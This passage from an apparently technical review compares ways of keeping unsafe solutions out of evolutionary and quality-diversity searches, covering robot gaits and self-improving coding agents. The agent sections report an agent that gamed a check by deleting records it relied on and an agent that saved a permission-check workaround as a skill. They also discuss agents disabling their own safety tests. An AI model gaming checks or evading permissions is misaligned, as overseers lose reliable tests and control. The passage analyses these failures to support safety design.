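Suppose one gait is expected to improve speed by 0.10 m/s and has a 20% chance of being safe, while another is expected to improve it by 0.04 m/s and has a 90% chance. Multiplying each improvement by its chance of being safe gives 0.020 and 0.036, so the robot tries the safer gait. After each trial, it updates its estimates of both speed and force.

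Papaspyros and colleagues tested four kinds of damage, with 30 trials per run. With the original method, a median of about 29 of the 30 trials were unsafe. A version that treated speed and low force as two separate goals still had more than 22 unsafe trials. The constrained method had fewer than 10 for three kinds of damage and 14 for the other. This is much better, but even ten hard impacts could break an expensive robot.

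Some unsafe trials result from poor predictions, but the formula also lets the robot take known risks. If the prediction for the first gait were 0.20 m/s instead of 0.10, its value would be 0.040, and the robot would try it despite an 80% chance that it was unsafe. A team could instead rule out any gait with less than, say, a 95% chance of being safe. The robot might then have no gait it was allowed to try, in which case it should stop and wait for help.

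The robot's surroundings also matter. In *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) gave a damaged robot a series of targets to reach among obstacles, without returning it to a starting position between trials. The robot had a repertoire of about 1,500 three-second movements built in simulation. It learned how the damage changed each one and planned a new route after every movement. The planner's scoring added 100 points for reaching a target and subtracted 1,000 for a collision.

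With its right middle leg removed, the real six-legged robot needed a median of 13 movements per target in one arena and 18 in another. Without learning, it needed 28 and 25, and tended to get stuck on the obstacle. But the collision penalty only lowers a route's score. If we ignore discounting, a route with a 5% chance of collision is still worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 points, so the planner will take it if no safer route scores higher. The robot also can't create new movements, so if damage makes every suitable movement in its repertoire unsafe, the planner has no safe option.

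*Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) addresses gaits that, like the overheating one, look good in a short trial but deteriorate later. Before any online trials, a simulated six-legged robot with various kinds of leg damage ran each candidate gait for twelve segments of 0.75 seconds and then for another three seconds. After new damage, the robot used the records of these runs to choose which gaits to try briefly, and extended a trial only if it began well.

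Kim's method also penalises uncertainty. It subtracts 0.5 standard deviations from a gait's predicted quality on the first trial and 0.35 after that. The comparison method, modelled on that of Cully and colleagues, adds 1.5 standard deviations, which encourages the robot to try uncertain gaits. Suppose one gait has a predicted quality of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and another has 0.5 with 0.05. After the first trial, Kim's method scores them at 0.46 and about 0.48 and picks the second, more predictable gait. The comparison method scores them at 1.2 and 0.575 and picks the first.

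Across 108 simulated tasks, the share of runs that ended with a very poor gait was 27.8 percentage points lower with Kim's method. In development tests, its cautious treatment of uncertainty appeared to contribute most clearly to the gains. Kim claims no formal safety guarantee. Each record covers only 12 seconds of walking, too short to detect slow overheating. A team worried about heat could record much longer walks in a simulator that models motor temperature.

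### Preferring parents that succeed

For robot arms, *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (August 2026) uses MAP-Elites Success, a variant that chooses parents first from solutions that complete the task. A language model writes the success condition, the score and several behaviour descriptors from a plain description of the task.

In five simulated runs of a mug-grasping task, the method found an average of 403 successful grasps. A simpler version, also based on a language model, found 145, and one with hand-written measures found 6. All three preferred successful parents, so the gain came from the descriptors and scores rather than from that preference.

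*Quality Diversity under Sparse Reward and Sparse Interaction* (2023), which also studied grasping, provides better evidence for the rule. Variants of MAP-Elites that first chose parents with a score above zero significantly outperformed three more elaborate quality-diversity algorithms. In grasping, most random movements never touch the object, so breeding from the few that do avoids many wasted trials.

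This preference still allows unsuccessful solutions to be parents early in the run, when the score guides the search towards its first successes, so successful solutions may have unsuccessful ancestors. A successful solution can also be unsafe. The expert condition for a successful grasp requires the mug to touch the gripper and not the table. A gripper that slams into the table and then lifts the mug would meet this condition, and the rule would favour it as a parent. A team should therefore give priority only to solutions that are both successful and safe, and should check any safety condition that a language model writes.

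The 2026 method also limits what the arm can try, partly to avoid unwanted collisions. The gripper starts within a 20-cm cube around the object, points downwards and then moves in a straight line that can't go down. These limits apply from the first trial and need no learned prediction, although the method has not yet run on a real arm. Such limits work for collisions because the designers know the gripper's path in advance, but they would not prevent overheating.

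## What changes when the evolving solutions are programs or AI agents?

Some recent systems evolve AI agents that rewrite their own code, choosing parents from an archive of earlier versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, Hyperagents, add almost any version that still works to the archive. They rely on isolation for safety, and neither checks whether a parent or its ancestors were safe. Barring unsafe parents may hinder the search less here than it does for gaits, because a language model can change much of a program in one edit. But the ban is harder to enforce, since an agent can copy ideas from agents it doesn't descend from.

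### How the Darwin Gödel Machine breeds agents

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a single coding agent, a program that gives a language model a programming task and lets it run commands and edit files. The language model itself stays the same throughout. The search changes the code around it, such as its tools and instructions. Each round has five steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
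2. Show another language model how the parent failed a task, and ask it to propose one improvement.
3. Have the parent make that improvement to a copy of its own code. The result is the offspring.
4. Test the offspring on ten programming tasks, then on about 50 more if it can still edit code.
5. Store the offspring if it compiles and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

Step 5 is a minimal criterion that keeps only agents that can still edit code. Only 51.3% of the agents produced on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, met it. This filter removes few stepping stones, because an agent that can't edit code can't produce offspring. A safety filter could remove many more stepping stones, since an unsafe agent may be an excellent programmer.

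The archive has no niches and agents never leave it, so an unsafe agent can remain a parent for the rest of the run. In MAP-Elites, a better safe solution can replace an unsafe one in its cell.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. The formula excludes agents with a perfect score. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves only 20% but has no offspring yet gets 0.047, so the search picks it almost half as often.

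Breeding from weaker agents seems to have helped. The full system raised its score on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 50.0% in 80 rounds, while a version that always bred from the best agent reached 39.7%. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the full system scored 38.0% and the other version 30.0%. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, so that gap is probably real. The best SWE-bench agent also had two ancestors that scored below their parents. However, being worse at programming doesn't mean that these ancestors were unsafe.

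### What Hyperagents adds

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed procedure for proposing improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which writes the next version of both. The meta agent can read every earlier agent in the archive and its test results.

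| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents admitted | Those that compile and can still edit code | Those that compile |
| Effect of score on parent choice | Higher scores help, with a fixed midpoint of 0.5 | Higher scores help, with the average of the top three as the midpoint |
| Effect of earlier offspring | Each one that can edit code lowers the chance | Each one that compiles lowers the chance |
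| Agents barred from breeding | Those with a perfect score | None |
| Role of safe ancestry | None | None |

The moving midpoint gradually reduces the influence of old agents. If the average score of the top three agents rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the score part of the weight for an agent at 0.5 falls from 0.5 to 0.12. This part never reaches zero, so an old unsafe agent could still become a parent late in the run.

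In the main experiments by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, the agents could not edit the rule for choosing parents, the evaluator, the test data or the underlying language model. In a side experiment, the agents could rewrite the parent rule. Their average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.532 for the handwritten rule and 0.428 for random choice, though the differences were not statistically significant. A team that bans unsafe parents should prevent agents from editing the parent rule, because an edit could remove the ban.

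Hyperagents can also carry what they have learned into a new search. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used agents evolved to review papers and design rewards for robots to start a search for agents that grade mathematical solutions. The best new agents scored 0.630 after 50 rounds. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. Almost all the benefit therefore came from the meta agent, which makes the changes. As with the seeds in section four, safe ancestry in the new search goes back only as far as the transferred agent, and a flaw in its meta agent could affect every later version.

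### What the safeguards cover

Both systems ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access. People monitored the experiments, and the systems logged every code change. Hyperagents also withheld the final test tasks from the agents.

Isolating programs, like testing gaits in a simulator, lets the team try an unsafe solution without harming anything outside. But that solution can still produce offspring, because neither the admission rules nor the parent-selection formulas include a safety test.

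The Darwin Gödel Machine records each agent's lineage so that people can review changes and return to earlier versions, but the search itself does not use this record for safety. Because each agent has only one parent, it would be easy to find the direct descendants of an unsafe agent and prune them as described in section six.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents. However, one agent cheated in a separate run that was meant to stop agents from reporting tool use that had never happened. After only two edits in its lineage, it earned a perfect score without fixing the problem by removing records that the check relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. Hiding the checking code from agents made cheating less common but did not prevent it.

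A program may be able to disable its own safety test, whereas a gait can't alter the thermometer that measures the temperature of its motors. If the tampering goes unnoticed, selection favours it. Under the parent formula above, an agent that disabled its test and scored 0.9 would be a parent about 3.7 times as often as one that left the test intact and scored 0.4, if both had the same number of offspring.

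Zhang, Zhao and colleagues list this kind of cheating as a risk and describe a milder failure, in which an agent accepted 99% of the papers it reviewed. A later version detected and corrected the bias.

Later systems also rely on isolation. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) notes that a faulty or hostile edit can persist in an agent's descendants, but it includes no dedicated safety audits of the evolved agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses ancestry to guide its search by the productivity of whole families of agents. A team could use similar records for safety, by counting unsafe descendants and no longer breeding from parents that have too many.

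Other work suggests that agents can become less safe as they improve. *SEABench* (2026) compared agents that had learned from their own experience with agents that had not. Learning raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%, but it also raised the number of safety failures from 833 to 1,105 in 3,435 attempts. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) found reports of declining safety whether agents changed their models, memories, tools or workflows. These results concern self-improving agents in general, so they don't show that breeding from an archive caused the decline.

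### Does control cost creativity?

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) discusses searches meant to keep producing new things without a fixed goal. The designer sets the conditions for the search but can't predict which intermediate results will prove valuable, so a rule that blocks dangerous results may also block the way to useful ones.

Ecoffet and colleagues compare two imaginary societies trying to develop a technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that could be used as weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what they may study and share, which is safer but could greatly slow progress. They don't say where the balance should lie, and they offer few confident recommendations.

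They do propose an experiment in which a MAP-Elites search would receive one list of niches to fill with high-scoring solutions and another list of niches in which it must never find any. Its designers would control the search by choosing which elites breed. The experiment would show how much of the useful part of the map a search loses by avoiding the dangerous part. It wouldn't solve the problem of the overheating gait, though, because safe and unsafe gaits can share a niche.

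Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (*Position*, 2026; first posted in 2025) argue that safety research must come before the deployment of open-ended AI. Such a system keeps producing things that are harder to predict from what came before, so the safety of its current output is weak evidence that its later output will be safe. They also describe a trade-off between safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third.

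Their suggestions include exploring only near behaviours known to be safe, limiting how much each version may change, and having people decide which results pass to the next round. They don't call for broad limits on open-ended research, and they accept looser rules for low-stakes uses such as art and games.

The earlier experiments support part of this argument, since strict filters narrowed the search in Chromaria and, with crossover, on the game maps. Exploring only near known safe solutions could hinder the search even more, because it also rules out the large mutations that can jump across a region of unsafe solutions.

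But the trade-off isn't inevitable, because a filter that removes dead ends can help a search, as it did in the maze experiments.

How many improvements a filter blocks also depends on the quality of its test. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) studied self-improving agents that screened their own updates. Screening cut the share of accepted updates that made the agent worse from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the share of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The screening results agreed with results on new tasks only about 56% of the time. A more accurate test might have reduced both kinds of error.

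### Repairing an unsafe program or starting again

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to a ban on unsafe parents. They asked language models to improve small programs that must check permissions before acting. Each lineage began with a correct program, called the founder.

One experiment compared two ways of trying to repair each of 42 programs that had become unsafe. One method kept editing the current program, while the other made every edit to the founder. Both used the same tests and initial reports of what had gone wrong. After six generations, 14 lineages were still unsafe under the first method and one under the second.

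The difference depended on the language model. One model repaired its failures whether it started from a safe ancestor or an unsafe descendant, while another accounted for most of the remaining failures. Two stronger models left far fewer programs unsafe. At least for weaker models, returning to a safe ancestor seems better than repairing an unsafe descendant.

This result supports barring unsafe parents, but the conditions favoured that rule. The founder already worked correctly, so the search didn't have to cross an unsafe region to find its first good solution. The experiment also measured recovery from a failure and didn't test whether unsafe programs could lead to better safe ones.

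Programs could still improve under strict testing. In a larger study by the same team, lineages that had to pass the full tests from the start ended with correct programs that needed on average over 43% fewer resources to run than their founders. That figure excludes the resources used for testing, which may outweigh the savings if a program runs only a few times. This fits Sheth and colleagues' point that safety can reduce speed.

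Large mutations are another reason to expect a filter to hinder the search less here. In section five, filtering did about as well as breeding from unplayable maps when mutations were large. A language model can also replace a whole component in one edit, so it may not need a series of unsafe intermediate versions. But this is an inference from game maps, and some program changes may be too large to make safely in one step.

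### Safe today, unsafe tomorrow

An agent's behaviour depends on its language model, its instructions and the systems around it, whereas a robot gait repeats the same motor commands each time it runs. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 33.0% of tasks with one language model and 59.5% with another, although its code was the same. A safety test with the first model might therefore be weak evidence of how safe the agent is with the second.

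Rare failures are also easy to miss. If an agent does something unsafe in one of every 1,000 runs, 60 tests have only a 6% chance of revealing it, and 200 tests have an 18% chance.

Even a program that passes every test can become unsafe when its surroundings change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves the result of a permission check to avoid repeating it. This is safe as long as the agent can tell when the permission changes. If the service later lets one account pass permission to another, the first account may withdraw it without the agent noticing, and the agent then continues to act without permission.

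Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested how an archive handles a change in permission rules. They ran 48 searches using the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for choosing parents and updating the archive, and changed the rules partway through each search. In 22 searches, an unsafe program stayed in first place because of old scores, although the archive also contained a correct program. After they retested the stored programs and updated the scores, no winners were unsafe on the main tests, but three were unsafe on new combinations of events.

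They also ran 72 searches to find out whether it was enough to retest only the parents:

| Retest parents | Retest the program in use | Unsafe at the end, main tests | Unsafe at the end, new tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 22 | 23 |
| Yes | No | 22 | 23 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

Retesting only the parents did not help, because the system kept using old unsafe programs. Retesting the program in use solved most of the problem, even though some parents were unsafe. The difference between two failures and none is too small to show that safe parents made the final programs safer.

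A team also has to decide what to do when every candidate fails. Some systems keep the current program, even if it has also just failed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead went back to a version that still passed, or paused the program if none did.

### No single violation number

The overheating gait exceeds its limit by 12 °C, so an offspring that exceeds it by less is closer to being safe. But agents can do many kinds of harm that have no common unit. For example, if one agent reveals a password in one of every 100 runs and another deletes an unimportant file in one of every ten, it isn't obvious which is closer to being safe.

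*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring different harms separately unless there is an explicit rule for combining them. Several methods from earlier sections need such a rule. Penalty methods need it to calculate the deduction, two-population methods to rank unsafe solutions, and methods that tighten a criterion over time to define the limit they lower. Counting failed tests would give a combined score, but that score would depend on how many tests the team had written for each kind of harm.

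A hard filter avoids this problem because it needs only a pass or fail on each requirement. But an agent that refuses every request would pass, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues also checked whether each program completed the work it was allowed to do.

### Ideas that spread outside a lineage

Unlike a gait, an agent can also learn from the code, notes and test logs of agents outside its lineage.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) deliberately encourages this. The system chooses two parents at a time, favouring agents that score well and solve different tasks from their nearest neighbours. Each parent sees the other's code changes, logs and results before producing its own offspring. The archive then accepts offspring that compile and have basic coding ability.

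On SWE-bench, this system reached 71.0%, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced a similar number of agents. Teams therefore have a good reason to share information between lineages. Sharing makes safe ancestry harder to track, however, because each offspring gets its code from one parent but may get ideas from both, much as in the crossover example in section six.

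The problem is greater in Hyperagents, where the meta agent can read the whole archive. Some agents also developed a memory that passed from one version to the next, and one entry suggested combining the strengths of versions 55 and 64. Suppose an unsafe agent enters the archive after round 40 of a 100-round search that adds one agent per round. It may have only three direct descendants, but all 60 later agents could have read its code. Deleting only those three could leave copies of the code in other agents, while deleting all 60 would discard many that never used it. Chen's count of lower-scoring ancestors in Loreley had a similar uncertainty.

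Unsafe ideas can outlast the agent or task that produced them. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check and saves it as a reusable skill. Deleting the record of the original task leaves the skill in place, and a model trained on the agent's later work may learn the workaround too. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that an unsafe influence can go unnoticed for several sessions before it affects behaviour.

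A useful lineage record therefore has to include what each agent read as well as the code it inherited. Gong and colleagues suggest a graph that links each system to the code, data and skills it came from. Researchers can use the graph to find agents that might have picked up an unsafe idea, but they have to test those agents to learn which ones did.

When a team bars an unsafe agent from breeding, it should also remove the agent's code and detailed logs from anything later agents can read. Otherwise, later agents could still copy its ideas even though they can't inherit them directly. But if the team removes every trace, later agents may repeat the same mistake. The team could keep a short description of the failure and a test that detects it, and store the original code where only people can see it.

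### Archives that collect harmful outputs

Some archives contain unsafe material on purpose. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method by Samvelyan and colleagues, uses quality-diversity search to collect varied prompts that cause a language model to give harmful answers. Developers can use these prompts to find and fix the model's weaknesses. Sheth and colleagues cite the method as an example of how open-ended search can improve safety.

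Excluding harmful results from such an archive would defeat its purpose, and requiring every prompt to descend from safe ones would make little sense. The safety rules have to govern access and use instead. The team needs to decide who can read the prompts, which models may receive them and where those models run. It should also keep the archive away from agents that learn from stored examples, unless they need it for testing or defence.

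## How do the designs compare on one worked example?

A search with only a few niches can be solved by hand, which makes it easy to see how many evaluations each design needs. In the example below, a filter takes about 67 times as many evaluations as a penalty when the only easy route to a good niche runs through an unsafe one. When there is also a safe route, the filter takes about twice as many. The example is a model with invented probabilities, so it shows how the designs differ but not how long a real search would take.

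### The model

Niches A and B hold safe solutions, niche U holds an unsafe one, and niche C is empty. The team wants a safe solution in C. If the solutions are gaits, U could hold the overheating gait, and C could be the niche for a similar gait that stays cool.

In each evaluation, the search picks a parent uniformly from the solutions that may breed and mutates it once. The child lands in C with probability 0.01 if its parent is U, 0.0001 if its parent is B, and 0 if its parent is A.

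These numbers would arise if B needed two specific changes to become C, each with a 1% chance per mutation. U already has one of the changes and needs only the other. A single mutation of B has to make both, with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, because a child of B with only the first change is unsafe and lands in U. The solutions in A and B are seeds with no unsafe ancestors. All other offspring leave the archive unchanged.

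An event with probability p per evaluation takes 1/p evaluations on average. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) uses this fact to calculate how long MAP-Elites takes. For each step, it multiplies the chance of picking the right parent by the chance of the right mutation, then inverts the product to get the average wait. The total is the sum of these waits.

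### Without a safe route

A penalty leaves U in place, because no safe solution competes for its cell. The search picks U and B a third of the time each, so each evaluation reaches C with probability 0.01/3 + 0.0001/3 ≈ 0.0034. Reaching C takes about 300 evaluations on average. In 99% of runs, C's parent is U.

A filter keeps only A and B. The search picks B half the time, so the probability is 0.0001/2 = 0.00005 and the wait is 20,000 evaluations. C never has an unsafe ancestor.

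The FI-MAP-Elites algorithm of Sfikas and colleagues alternates between two archives. U is alone in the infeasible archive, so it gets half of all draws. This raises the probability to about 0.005 and shortens the wait to about 200 evaluations, but U is the parent in 99.5% of runs. *Talakat* (2018) applied another algorithm, Constrained MAP-Elites, to levels for a shooting game. If the search used that algorithm and picked uniformly among A, B and U, the wait would be about 300 evaluations again.

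Suppose the team uses the penalty but removes U after an audit at 100 evaluations finds it unsafe. By then there is a 28% chance that C exists and descends from U. The chance is 63% if the audit comes after 300 evaluations and 96% after 1,000. If C does descend from U, it stays in the archive after U is removed, even though its parent was unsafe. If C hasn't been found by the audit at 100, the search has only A and B left and needs another 20,000 evaluations on average to find it. Across both cases, the average is about 14,000. Deleting U's descendants too would restore safe ancestry, but it would raise the average to about 20,000, the same as using a filter from the start.

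These averages matter less if the team can run only 1,000 evaluations. The filter then finds C in 5% of runs, the penalty in 97% and the two archives in 99%. *Usefulness of infeasible solutions in evolutionary search* (While and Hingston, 2013) similarly argues that, on two simple test problems from earlier work, keeping infeasible solutions mainly changes the chance of finding the best solution rather than how the running time grows.

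The number of evaluations a filter needs also rises steeply with the number of changes required. If B needed three changes to become C, with two unsafe niches on the way, a search with a filter would take two million evaluations. A search with a penalty would take about 700 if it started with the first unsafe niche occupied, because it could make the remaining changes one at a time.

Theorists have studied the same effect with low scores in place of unsafe solutions. *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021) considers a search that must flip k particular bits of an n-bit string at once to cross a valley of low scores. The chance per attempt is roughly 1/nᵏ, so each extra bit multiplies the expected number of attempts by about n. In *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution* (2015), an algorithm that sometimes accepts a worse solution can cross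 such a valley step by step. When the valley is wide, this algorithm is much faster than one that has to jump, but both take a long time.

*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) gives a proof for MAP-Elites itself that involves infeasible solutions. The problem is set cover, where the task is to include every item on a list using the combination of sets with the lowest total weight. A solution receives a large penalty for each missing item, and its niche is the number of items it covers. With m items there are m + 1 niches, and only the last contains feasible solutions.

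MAP-Elites keeps incomplete solutions as parents because they don't compete with complete ones, and it adds sets step by step. It finds a complete solution that costs at most ln m + 1 times the minimum, and the number of evaluations it needs grows polynomially with the size of the problem. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm with the same penalty and population size can need exponentially many evaluations, even to meet a much looser cost limit. The proof doesn't cover a hard filter, but a filter would leave parents only in the last niche.

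### With a safe detour

Suppose there is also a safe niche D between B and C. A child of B lands in D with probability 0.01, and a child of D lands in C with probability 0.01.

With the filter, the search starts with A and B, so it reaches D after about 2/0.01 = 200 evaluations. It then has three parents, so it needs about 3/0.01 = 300 more to reach C, or about 500 in total. The table compares the designs with and without D.

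| Design | Evaluations until C, without D | Runs where C's parent is unsafe | Evaluations until C, with D | Runs where C's parent is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty | 300 | 99% | 250 | 75% |
| Filter | 20,000 | 0% | 500 | 0% |
| Two archives | 200 | 99.5% | 180 | 91% |
| Penalty, with U removed after 100 evaluations | 14,000 | 28% | 400 | 27% |

How much a filter hinders the search therefore depends on whether a safe route exists, even a fairly long one. With the filter, the search would need about 19,000 evaluations to complete a chain of 18 safe steps, each with probability 0.01. That is slightly fewer than it would need to make the direct jump from B.

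The other designs remain unsafe even when a safe route exists. With a penalty, three out of four runs still reach C through U, because U is still one mutation away from C.

Real archives have many more parents than this example. If U were one of 13,000 elites and there were no safe route, the penalty would take about 1.3 million evaluations and the filter about 130 million. Two archives would still take about 200 if U were the only unsafe elite, but 200,000 if there were 1,000 unsafe elites.

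### Unsafe trials

The filter can run about as many unsafe trials as the other designs. Without D, it makes 20,000 evaluations. Half of them use B as the parent, and 1% of B's children land in U, so it runs about 100 unsafe trials. The penalty and the two archives each breed from U about 100 times before reaching C. If all of U's other children are unsafe, these designs also run about 100 unsafe trials.

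With D available, the filter runs only about two unsafe trials, compared with about 75 for the penalty and 90 for the two archives. On a physical robot, a safe route therefore affects damage as well as speed. *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a team expecting breakages could prepare several identical robots and limit unsafe trials to that number. Most teams could not afford the 75 to 90 robots that the penalty or the two archives would need under that limit.

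To avoid unsafe trials, the method in that paper assumes a maximum rate at which the safety measurement can change as the parameters change. Suppose a gait settles at 80 °C, the safety limit is 86 °C, and the temperature changes by at most 3 °C per unit of change in the parameters. Every gait within a distance of (86 − 80)/3 = 2 must then be safe. The method draws such a region around each recently tested safe solution and moves any new candidate outside these regions to a nearby point inside one. It estimates the maximum rate from data, so the regions can be wrong, but on test functions it found the best solution with few or no unsafe trials. *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to solutions made of yes-or-no choices.

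In the model, this kind of search never reaches C without D. Every region contains only safe solutions, so the regions can't extend across the unsafe gap, and the search moves any jump from B to C back to B's side. *BOATS* (2024) shows this with one parameter that is safe from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15. The best value was 14, but a search that started in the first range never reached it. Starting near 14 would have solved the problem.

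Some methods are designed to work within this limitation. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) aims only for the best solution in the largest safe set reachable from the seed. The robot in *Proprioceptive Safe Active Navigation and Exploration for Planetary Environments* (2026) explores only from the edges of the safe area it is already in, because it may have no safe way to reach another.

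*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem for robots. It first learns which states a backup controller can recover from. It can then try a controller from anywhere in the search space and switch to the backup before the robot leaves those states. In the model, the team could try a direct jump to C and stop each unsafe attempt in time. This works only if the hazard builds up slowly enough to interrupt.

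### When the safety test makes mistakes

So far, the filter's test has been perfect. Suppose instead that it misses a fraction m of unsafe solutions, independently each time. The filter correctly rejects the original solution in U, but B keeps producing similar ones. Each evaluation admits one with probability 0.005 × m, and C usually then descends from it. The table gives the results without the detour.

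| Unsafe offspring that pass the test | Evaluations until C | Runs where C's parent is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20,000 | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 19,800 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18,200 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 2,100 | 90% |

With a test that catches 99% of hazards, C therefore uses an unsafe parent in half of all runs. The search also gets faster as the test gets worse, so a team that tracked only progress might attribute the extra speed to luck rather than to test errors.

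With the detour, C has an unsafe parent in only about 1.2% of runs at the same 1% miss rate. The filtered search finds C so quickly that few unsafe offspring get past the filter first. The filter's guarantee is therefore weakest where there is no safe route, which is also where it slows the search most.

Only one evaluation in 200 produces an unsafe offspring in this model, but the share can be far higher in real searches. *The importance of being constrained* (2022) cites highly competitive optimizers that generated up to 93% infeasible points on some difficult problems, although "infeasible" there meant outside the allowed range of the variables.

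The opposite error, rejecting safe solutions, does less harm. If the test rejected 10% of them at random, the wait without D would rise from 20,000 to about 22,000 evaluations, and C's ancestors would still be safe.

A safety guarantee should therefore cover the whole run rather than a single test. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves one by induction from a safe starting set, much like the argument in section four. Because the proof allows for measurement error, it guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state the agent visits is safe. With δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance of any violation during the run. The filter's test in the model could miss no more than about one hazard in 1,900 to keep the chance of an unsafe parent for C below 5%.

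### A filter with a record of excluded behaviours

A team can combine a filter with a second grid that records what the excluded solutions did. U enters the second grid but never breeds. Reaching C still takes 20,000 evaluations, or 500 with D, and its ancestors are as safe as with the filter alone. In novelty search, the record also keeps an excluded behaviour from counting as new if it appears again.

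The record can show how much better a solution could score if a constraint were relaxed. In the run that Kimbrough and colleagues traced, where lower scores were better, one infeasible solution scored 4.47, compared with 4.58 for the best feasible one. It broke a single constraint, by 0.23 against a limit of 4.64. A designer who could relax that constraint cheaply would want to know this. If the constraint were a motor's temperature limit, this information might justify buying a better motor.

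If the record were also used to screen new offspring by their closest neighbour, as in the 2009 method in section one, the screen would block the goal in the model, because C is one change away from U and two from B. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the 2009 method usually ran only slightly fewer unsafe trials than an evolutionary algorithm that ignored safety. When all the seeds came from one isolated safe region, none of the methods they tested found the best solution, which lay outside that region. With seeds from two regions, the 2009 method found it in some settings, but ran unsafe trials in the process.

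### Unsafe breeding in simulation, then fresh seeds

The second combination confines unsafe parents to a simulator. The team runs the two-archive search there and finds C after about 200 simulated evaluations. It then tests C thoroughly on the real robot, under supervision and with a way to stop it. If C passes, the team starts a new physical search with a filter from A, B and C. Baumann and colleagues note that safe starting controllers for robots can often come from simulation.

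This replaces 20,000 physical evaluations with one careful test. If the tests are correct, every ancestor in the physical run is safe, although C had an unsafe parent in the simulator. A team that can't accept an unsafe parent even in simulation could use the simulator only to learn that C is reachable, and then have an engineer design a new seed for that niche by hand.

The main risk is simulator error. If each simulated solution for C had an independent one-in-three chance of working on the robot, the team would need an average of about 600 simulated evaluations and three physical tests. But if the candidates for C share an error of the kind described in section six, they may all fail.

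### The designs side by side

The costs in the table come from the model. The table also includes Fioravanzo and Iacca's map, whose axes are constraint violations. A and B have no violations, so they compete for the same cell and the map keeps only one of them. C can enter only by beating the one that was kept.

| Design | What it stores | What may breed | Is ancestry safe? | Cost in search | Typical failure |
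| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty | Safe and unsafe elites in one archive | Everything stored | No | Low, about 300 evaluations | An unsafe elite keeps a cell that no safe solution reaches |
| Violations as map axes | The best solution at each level of violation | Everything stored | No | Low, about 200 if C can enter | Safe solutions compete for one cell, so variety is lost |
| Hard filter | Only solutions that pass | Everything stored | Yes, if the seeds are safe and the test misses nothing | 20,000 without a safe route, 500 with one | The search stays in one safe region, or a missed hazard spreads |
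| Two archives | Safe and unsafe elites separately | Both, in turn | No | Lowest here, about 200 | Descendants end up just inside the limit, where test errors matter most |
| Late audit and pruning | Everything until the audit | Everything until the audit | Only if all unsafe lineages are found and deleted | About 14,000, or 20,000 if descendants go too | The unsafe lineage has already spread |
| Screening before each trial | Tested solutions and an estimated safe region | Safe solutions | Yes, if the estimate is right | C is out of reach without a safe route | The search can't leave the region around its seeds |
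| Filter with a record of excluded behaviours | Safe elites, with excluded behaviours in a second grid | Safe elites only | Same as the filter | Same as the filter, plus storage | Screening offspring against the record can block good solutions |
| Unsafe breeding in simulation, then fresh safe seeds | Both kinds in simulation, only passing solutions on the robot | Both kinds in simulation, only safe ones on the robot | Yes within the physical run, if its tests are correct | About 200 simulated evaluations and one physical test | The simulator's errors carry over into the seeds |
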